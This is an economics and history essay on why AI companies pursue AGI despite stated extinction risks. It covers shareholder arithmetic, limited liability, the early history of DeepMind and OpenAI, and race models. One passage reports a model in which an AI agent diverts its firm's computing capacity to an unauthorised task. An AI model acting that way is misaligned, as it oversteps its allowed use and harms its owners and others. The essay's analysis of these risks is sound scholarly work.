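# Why firms pursue artificial general intelligence despite its existential risks

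## The puzzle and its arithmetic

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are spending very large sums to build it, and the people who run them have said for years that it might end in disaster. In 2023 the chief executives of those three companies signed a public statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the odds of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites his estimate as evidence that company leaders share the worry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk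 factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Amodei's phrase is slightly broader, since a civilization can recover from a catastrophe. Nolan and many others still treat his figure as his "p(doom)", the field's term for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

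A firm that caused human extinction would have no customers, no valuable assets and no living owners. Even without laws, self-interest keeps most companies from destroying themselves, and it should be a stronger deterrent when the owners would die too. Why, then, does it not stop firms from pursuing artificial general intelligence?

Firms may pursue AGI partly because of what they think they are building. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which comes close to describing a product that could do most of what employers now pay people to do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it without reference to economic value, as an AI that can match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The Charter's definition makes investors' interest easier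 to understand. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis from a future AGI towards present-day politics, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### One firm's sum

Suppose a firm worth $500 billion can spend $100 billion on a project to build AGI. The project has a 30% chance of adding $2 trillion to the firm's value, a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 60% chance of coming to nothing. The numbers are invented, though 10% is the bottom of Amodei's range. In billions of dollars, the shareholders' expected gain is

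0.30 × 2,000 − 0.10 × 500 − 100 = 600 − 50 − 100 = 450.

The middle term is the firm's entire loss from extinction, because the firm can lose no more than its $500 billion. A board that looked only at this sum would approve the project almost regardless of the danger. Even if the chance of extinction were 70%, with success the only other outcome, the shareholders would still be $150 billion ahead in expectation.

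If a life is valued at $1 million, far less than governments use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A 10% chance of those deaths is an expected loss of $800 trillion, nearly 1,800 times what the shareholders stand to gain. If the firm's profit were the only benefit, the chance of extinction would have to be below about one in 16,000 for the project to be worthwhile for the world as a whole.

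AGI might also benefit people who own no shares, by bringing cures and cheap goods. To outweigh the expected deaths at these odds, success would have to be worth about $333,000 to every person alive. Some believers in AGI would say that it is worth that and more, so the arithmetic alone does not show that the project is wrong. But the firm does not have to consider what success is worth to everyone, because it can arrive at its own figure of $450 billion without doing so.

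Economists call the $800 trillion an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in making it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a milder case, in which firms hand part of their production to an AI agent that values the firm's profit but also values a "proxy score" from a task nobody authorised. The agent diverts some of the firm's AI capacity to that task. Diverted capacity earns nothing, so the owners have a reason to limit the diversion. But it can also harm other firms, and the owners have less incentive to prevent that harm. Each investor in AI capacity accounts for his own exposure to the loss but assumes that his investment doesn't affect its probability. Falling output restrains further diversion in the model, because it makes useful AI services more profitable at the margin and the agent also values profit.

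Anthropic warned investors about this sort of spillover, saying that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI, not only its own, could hurt its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

### Firms too poor to pay

Limited liability is the usual explanation for why companies take risks with other people's safety. Under this rule, shareholders can lose only what they invested, whatever harm the firm does. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, give the example of someone who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, pointed out that a dangerous firm can therefore be worth owning even when its net value to society is negative. The owners collect the profits while the victims bear any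 damage that exceeds the firm's assets, so too much money goes into hazardous industries.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell had already analyzed how this affects precautions. A party is "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay in full for the harm it may be liable for. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000.

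In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral person who is liable for any harm he causes, but whose assets *y* are less than *L*, will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Each extra dollar of care saves him less than it saves society, so he takes too little care, and if his assets are low enough he takes none. He will also take up activities that he should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because taking proper care then frees him from liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely.

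The hypothetical AI firm could buy a safety measure that would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. Under this formula, at $1 million a life, the measure is worth $400 trillion to the world. The firm gains 5% of its own $500 billion, or $25 billion, so it would pay $20 billion for the measure but not $30 billion.

Insurance might close some of this gap, because an insurer that could observe firms' precautions would charge careless firms more. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay, and cover for the largest disasters may be unavailable. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

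The law professor Lynn LoPucki would say this explains a good deal of the AI companies' conduct. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) describes parent companies that put dangerous work into thinly funded subsidiaries, take out the profits as dividends and abandon the subsidiaries if something goes wrong. He names AI among the technologies that make the practice more destructive. He cites an estimate that American business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, about a fifth of national output. He proposes making those who control a company personally liable for the injuries it causes, while passive investors keep their protection. This would answer Easterbrook and Fischel's best argument, which LoPucki accepts, that nobody could safely own a few shares in many firms if any shareholder could owe all of a company's debts.

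In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applied the question to frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. He took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay that much. Based on mid-2025 figures, many of the start-ups could not, although Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money. Trout then asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. His gut feeling was that they would not. He concluded that competition for market share and the beliefs of the companies' leaders distort their choices at least as much as limited assets do. A gut feeling is weak evidence, but Trout works for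 a company that underwrites AI risks and had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the main problem, so he had no obvious motive for changing his mind.

### The owners die too

Limited liability does not explain why firms would risk extinction. Unlimited liability would be no greater deterrent, because no one would be left to sue shareholders or collect damages. More importantly, limited liability would not cap a shareholder's loss at the value of his shares, because he would die along with everyone else.

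An investor with $100,000 of the invented firm's stock owns one five-millionth of the company, and his part of the expected gain is $90,000. He also bears a 10% risk of death. If his life is valued at $10 million, that risk costs him $1 million, about eleven times what he gains, so he ought to object.

Yet he can do nothing useful about it alone. If he sells, somebody else owns the shares, the project goes ahead, and he faces the same risk of death without the $90,000. If he votes against the project, he casts one vote in five million. As long as he expects the work to continue whatever he does, he does best to keep his shares and perhaps buy more. Five million such people voting together would reject the project, because the danger to them, valued at $5 trillion, exceeds their $450 billion of profit. But shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares, and on these figures the profit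 outweighs the personal danger for anyone with more than about $1.1 million of stock.

A founder with 2% of the company is far above that threshold. His expected gain is $9 billion, while the risk to his life is still equivalent to a $1 million loss.

The $10 million figure cannot support that comparison. It is of the same order as official values. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. But such a value reflects what people will pay for "a small reduction of their risk of fatality", in the words of a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026). If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, then together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death. That does not mean any of them would sell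 their life for that amount, and a one-in-ten chance of dying is ten thousand times the risk they were paying to avoid.

A founder might reasonably want far more than $1 million to accept a one-in-ten chance of dying, or refuse at any price, depending on how quickly extra billions lose their value to him. Still, he would have to value his life at more than $90 billion for the calculation to come out against the project. Concentrated ownership partly explains how a company's controllers could want a project that most of its shareholders should not want, but it does not explain why someone already very rich would take that risk to become richer.

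### What else might explain it

Unlike the small shareholder, the founder may be able to stop his company's project. There are several reasons he might not, and more than one could apply.

He may believe that somebody will build AGI regardless, and that his company would do it more safely than the others. If the chance of extinction is 15% without him and 10% with him, he saves lives by taking part. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Musk has indicated that he joined because AGI development would happen even without him. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

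A firm's leader may be racing, which means going faster or taking less care than he would without rivals, because one of them might build AGI first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that a disaster that would strike all the competitors alike does not affect the comparison between going first and holding back, so even the prospect of a very large disaster might not persuade them to wait.

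The prize may motivate him. In a winner-take-all contest, the first to succeed gets nearly all the reward, so a poor chance of coming first can be worth more than a safe second place. Tan assumes that AGI is such a contest, but this is an open question.

Option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, normally favours delay. Suppose that for $20 billion the invented firm could wait a year and learn for certain whether its project would kill everyone. It would cancel the project if so, which would raise its expected gain from $450 billion to $490 billion. But if a rival had more than about an 8% chance of taking the prize during that year, the firm would do better to proceed immediately. Companies also use option value as a reason to continue, because staying at the frontier lets them choose to stop later, when they know more. In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI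 expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

The founder may also treat other people's deaths as an externality and leave them out of his decision, as in the firm's calculation. This explains why a company would take more risk than the public would choose, but not why he would accept the risk to himself.

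Finally, the danger may not be real, or he may not believe in it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a superintelligent machine that was stronger than people, greedy and hostile to their aims would have reason to keep them alive, as a prudent autocrat does because he gains more from living subjects than from dead ones. The argument seems to assume that people would still produce something the machine wants, but a machine that can do all their work might not need them to. Researchers are also divided. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which a minority, 38%, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Such doubt would not excuse the invented firm, however,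 because a founder who put the chance of extinction at 1%, a tenth of Amodei's lowest figure, would still be imposing an expected loss of $80 trillion on everyone else.

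## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010–2018

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when working on AGI was still eccentric. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2011, as NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* recounts, he answered questions about the risks for the website LessWrong. He gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" if that meant extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

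So Legg went ahead despite believing in the risk. When the interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build it, he called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected purely abstract safety research to be "very shaky". This argument has some merit, but a group can study how a kind of system behaves without also trying to build AGI itself, and Legg gave no reason for doing both. He also feared that if large companies and governments took the danger seriously, they might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

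Legg passed his worries on to recruits. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

DeepMind's early investors had different concerns. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post by an audience member at a physics conference that August, reports that Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who invested in DeepMind, told the conference that AIs superior to people would wipe them out. He wished more people would think about it. *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that the venture capitalist Peter Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he would invest no more, for reasons unrelated to extinction. He thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

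Hassabis also had a scientific motive, which was to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research in that case, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Calculations of a firm's expected profit leave out curiosity, but it may explain why people who are already financially comfortable would accept a danger that money could not compensate for.

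### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind was short of money and Hassabis was tired of raising it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis declined because Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Google won in 2014 mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* puts the price at $600 million.

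Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook, which a founder who cared most about money would have taken. He sold DeepMind to Google for less, and gave up a good deal of control, to get Google's computers and stop having to raise money.

The founders tried to keep some control by other means. They got Google to agree to an ethics and safety board, which Suleyman had pressed for harder than his colleagues. DeepMind declined to say who sat on it. One meeting took place at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the guests. Both went on to support OpenAI. According to Mallaby, they used what they had heard of DeepMind's plans to double-cross Hassabis.

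That hurt Hassabis's feelings and also undermined his plan for safety, which was to gather the best AI developers into one team, something like the Manhattan Project, so that they could take their time. The plan required that nobody else start a serious project. It also depended on trusting people who advised DeepMind because they were alarmed about AI, and some of them were worried enough to want their own laboratory.

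DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for more independence. They wanted the legal structure of a non-profit, so that a single corporation would not control very powerful AI. By May 2021 they had failed, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses, and the founders seem to have had little leverage. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to speed up its answer to ChatGPT. Staff interviewed for Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) said power was still shifting towards Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

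After 2014 DeepMind could no longer decide alone to stop, so staying at the frontier had less option value for its founders.

### OpenAI's first emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Their messages became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with others that OpenAI released.

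Altman did not say how dangerous he thought Google's AI would be, or how much safer his own would be. A month later he proposed that safety be "a first-class requirement" and that five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Researchers would be well paid, but their pay would not depend on what they built. The proposal was far from a plan to get rich. He also advised holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was running, which postponed one of the few possible tests of his belief that nobody could stop AI.

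Competition with DeepMind began before OpenAI's public launch. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff. In response, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked for a personal promise to ignore all other bids. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating human-like AI would pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

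OpenAI's leaders were telling interviewers that they would make AI safe by sharing it widely. In January 2016 someone whose name the court papers conceal warned Musk that this would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, largely conceded the point. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Musk replied "Yup" to his conclusion that OpenAI should become less open as AGI drew closer, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

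Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a more hopeful defence in comments for a magazine article in March 2016. He suggested that if many agents had roughly equal AI, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He did not claim to have all the answers and described OpenAI as an organisation for finding them. His argument is strongest when the danger is a malicious person controlling an AI. It is weaker if nobody can control the AIs, since more AIs would then mean more ways for things to go wrong.

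### Money and control, 2017–2018

Musk had insisted that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not give. In February 2016 Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails, an archive of documents from the trial. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

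By mid-2017 this looked far too little. Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. He thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. In July he listed what OpenAI had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI": have the best results every year, expand its cluster from 600 processors to 5,000, hire more people and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". The list consisted of ways to get ahead and included no safety research. Sutskever evidently assumed that whoever built AGI first would set the terms for everyone else, the winner-take-all view of AGI.

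The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own between 50% and 60% of it and have initial control, which he said would soon be diluted as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly because he feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared this fear, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their own decisions, which was why they had not objected sooner.

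The two had set out to protect the world from a concentration of power, yet they admitted that they had nearly agreed to one, partly because their shares looked good enough. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said they could leave and do something on their own or carry on as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

They stayed, but OpenAI was still short of money. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, estimated that DeepMind might be spending about $500 million a year, while Google's parent company made around $20 billion in profit. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk called this the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI's other leaders did not adopt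 the plan, and Musk left the board in February. That December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it would need billions of dollars a year. Altman had been working on a new way to raise money since before Musk left, and by March 2018 he was considering letting large companies invest for a capped return.

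### A promise to stop

In the January 2018 exchange, Brockman had argued that OpenAI's greatest asset was the moral high ground. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". The Charter that OpenAI published in April turned this into a commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

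Few companies promise to help a competitor win. Such a promise is hard to explain by a desire for profit alone, and if rivals had believed it, it might have eased competition in the last and most dangerous stage of a race.

But OpenAI reserved the right to judge whether a rival's values were good enough, and its founders had spent three years calling DeepMind, the most likely candidate, a possible dictatorship. Two laboratories at about the same stage might also each believe itself slightly ahead, in which case neither would have to stop. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists the promise to stop as surviving OpenAI's later restructuring, along with the rest of the Charter. Altman did not repeat it in the principles he wrote for OpenAI in April 2026, although he wrote there that no laboratory "can ensure a good future alone".

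### Better by us?

Altman's email of May 2015 contains the seed of an argument that founders of AI companies have used ever since, Anthropic's among them. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. If we enter, we have a real chance of being first.
4. Therefore, our entering makes the world safer.

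All three premises can be true and the conclusion false. Suppose that an existing laboratory would carry a 20% risk of extinction if it built AGI alone, and a more careful newcomer would carry 10%. With an even chance of either being first, and no effect of one on the other, the risk falls to 15%. But suppose also that the rivalry makes both of them hurry, which adds 7 percentage points to each. The existing laboratory is now at 27% and the newcomer at 17%, and the total risk is

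0.5 × 27% + 0.5 × 17% = 22%.

The newcomer is still the safer of the two, yet the world was safer without it.

More generally, let *a* be the existing laboratory's risk, *b* the newcomer's, *q* the newcomer's chance of being first, and *h* the risk that hurrying adds to each. Entry reduces the overall risk only if *h* is smaller than *q*(*a* − *b*). Here that limit is 5 points. If the newcomer had only a one-in-ten chance of being first, the limit would be 1 point. Musk's estimate in December 2018 implied that *q* was about zero, in which case OpenAI could do little for safety by competing. ChatGPT showed four years later that he was wrong about OpenAI's prospects.

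Nobody can measure *h*, but the correspondence contains some hints that it was above zero. DeepMind and OpenAI bid against each other for staff from the first day. In July 2017 Sutskever reported, as good news, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms in its own work. Six months later Karpathy warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" a few months later.

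The founders could answer that someone else would have started the race if they had not. If that newcomer were as careless as the existing laboratory and caused just as much hurry, each would carry a 27% risk, and OpenAI's entry in its place would have cut the risk to 22%. This is a good reply, but it requires more than Altman's first premise that somebody would build AGI. He would also have had to show that somebody would set up a well-funded challenger to Google at about the same time. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

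The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist is another answer. If the promise had been credible enough to reduce the effect of hurrying from 7 percentage points to 4, total risk would have been 19%, slightly lower than if the first laboratory had been left alone. That reduction depends largely on whether DeepMind believed the promise, and by 2018 it had little reason to trust OpenAI.

The founders feared dictatorship as well as extinction. Suppose that if the existing laboratory succeeds without killing everyone, there is a 10% chance that it becomes a dictatorship, and that the newcomer would never become one. If the existing laboratory works alone, the chance of extinction is 20% and the chance of dictatorship is 8%, for a total of 28%. If both compete, the chances are 22% and about 4%, for a total of 26%. Anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction should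 then favour the newcomer's entry, even though it makes extinction more likely. I suspect this is closer to how Musk and Altman saw things in 2015 than any calculation about extinction alone. But the argument fails if the newcomer is just as likely to become a dictatorship, because the total with both competing is then about 30%. Sutskever and Brockman wrote "Honest Thoughts" because they had noticed that OpenAI might be just as likely to become one.

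The next founder can make the same argument. Seeing two laboratories that are rushing, with risks of 27% and 17%, a founder might start a third with a risk of 10%. If the new laboratory's entry adds 3 percentage points to the risk at all three, and each is equally likely to win, the average risk falls from 22% to 21%, which is still higher than when there was only one laboratory.

### The unilateralist's curse

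Even founders who care only about the common good can go wrong together. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of *N* agents, any one of whom can carry out a project that affects everybody. Each wants to go ahead only if the project's true value is positive, but each sees that value with some random error. Let *p* be the probability that one agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

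1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five groups each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. The project can go ahead even when most groups correctly judge it dangerous, because the most optimistic group can act alone.

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). A sensible bidder therefore bids less than his own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar restraint to anyone who could act alone, under what they call the principle of conformity. Ideally the groups would pool their evidence or vote. In the example, even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the chance of approving the dangerous project to 20%, and a majority vote would reduce it to about 6%.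 Agents who cannot consult each other should demand a wider margin before acting, and that margin should grow with the number of others who could act.

The 67% is probably too high for AI. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had read some of the same books and attended at least one of the same meetings, so their errors were not independent. If all five groups made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 20%.

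Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that a project has the same value whoever undertakes it. This does not describe the choice facing OpenAI's founders, whose whole case was that it mattered who built AGI. But the curse then applies to a founder's judgement of whether his own entry would help. Of all the groups that might have challenged Google, the one most likely to do it was the one with the highest opinion of its own carefulness, and that opinion was the part of its reasoning that it could least easily check for itself.

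A broader objection is that lone action has often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall. I find this less reassuring for AGI than for medicine, because other doctors can correct a maverick doctor's mistake, but a mistake with AGI might leave no one alive to correct it.

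A vote among AI companies would not solve the problem either. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A 2018 vote among those able to build AGI would have left out researchers who had considered building it in 2010 and chosen to do something else.

One of their historical examples is uncomfortably close to Altman's "Manhattan Project for AI". In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Judging by his figures of February 2016, Musk had also overestimated how soon his rival might succeed. He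 left OpenAI when he thought it was losing, and later founded another AI company to compete with it.

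## Models of the race

Whether founding OpenAI made the world safer depended on *h*, the extra danger that comes from rivals hurrying each other, which nobody could measure. Philosophers and economists have instead tried to derive something like *h* by specifying what each competitor wants and working out how much care it would take. Their answers differ widely, mainly because they make different assumptions about how rivals respond when one competitor holds back.

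### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

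A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is no better than a disaster. OpenAI's founders, who feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, presumably had an *e* above 0. A company that cared only about profit would have high enmity if second place were worth very little.

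Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and succeed with probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). So it will overtake when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

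The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/*e* (or complete safety, if its lead is larger than *e*). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Both teams know that a disaster is the worst possible outcome for them, but they still run a 60% risk of one. At enmity 0.5, both would gain from an agreement to take full precautions, which would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. High enmity makes the race more dangerous, and at enmity 1 the follower has nothing to gain from such an agreement, because it gets zero from the leader's success.

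To see what more teams and more information do, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, skill counts for little and the result depends mostly on who cuts more corners. For μ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
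| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually increase the danger. When every team's capability is known to all, the best team's average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. The lead therefore halves when the number of teams rises from two to five, and the leader can give up less of it for safety. An exception occurs when skill matters a good deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

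Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it must take risks to win. Companies can hardly apply this finding, since they reveal their capabilities by selling their models and publishing their test scores. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams and building trust between them, which is more practical.

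In this model, no team can decline to race. The teams choose their precautions once, one of them builds the AI, and the only uncertainty is how carefully it does so. Analyzing a founder's decision about whether to build AI at all requires a different model.

### When the danger cancels out

In Tan's model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. The second player gets a share *S* of the prize. If the AGI is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

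going first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

going second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The term for the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*.

Suppose the prize is $2 trillion, the cost is $100 billion, the chance of safety is 90%, the second player gets nothing, and each player counts a disaster as a loss of $30 trillion. In billions of dollars, going first is worth 1,800 − 3,000 − 100 = −1,300, and going second is worth −3,000. Both are terrible, but going first is better by 1,700. If the disaster were ten times as bad, going first would be worth −28,300 and going second −30,000, so the difference would still be 1,700.

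With these numbers, a player will go first for any prize above $111 billion, although the project is worth doing for its own sake only if the prize exceeds about $3.4 trillion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A larger *D* widens it by raising the upper limit. The same projects go ahead, but the winner expects to regret more of them.

The cancellation depends on what "going second" means. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same danger. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that if nobody deploys both players get zero. Holding back then costs only *q*(1 − π)*D*, and with *S* = 0 going first is better when

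π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*.

The severity of the disaster now affects the choice again. With the numbers above, a player should go first only if it thinks its rival has more than a 43% chance of deploying. If the disaster is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 94%. A worse disaster therefore deters players unless they are almost certain that a rival will go ahead. Altman came close to expressing that certainty in his May 2015 email to Musk.

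Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025. In their model, as Tan describes it, two players choose before a race begins whether to cooperate on safe development. Cooperation is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. In the example, the danger is 3,000 and the advantage is 1,700, so a player who trusted the other to hold back (*q* = 0) would hold back too, but one who was sure that the other would deploy (*q* = 1) would race. The two results are compatible, and both depend mostly on what each side expects of the other.

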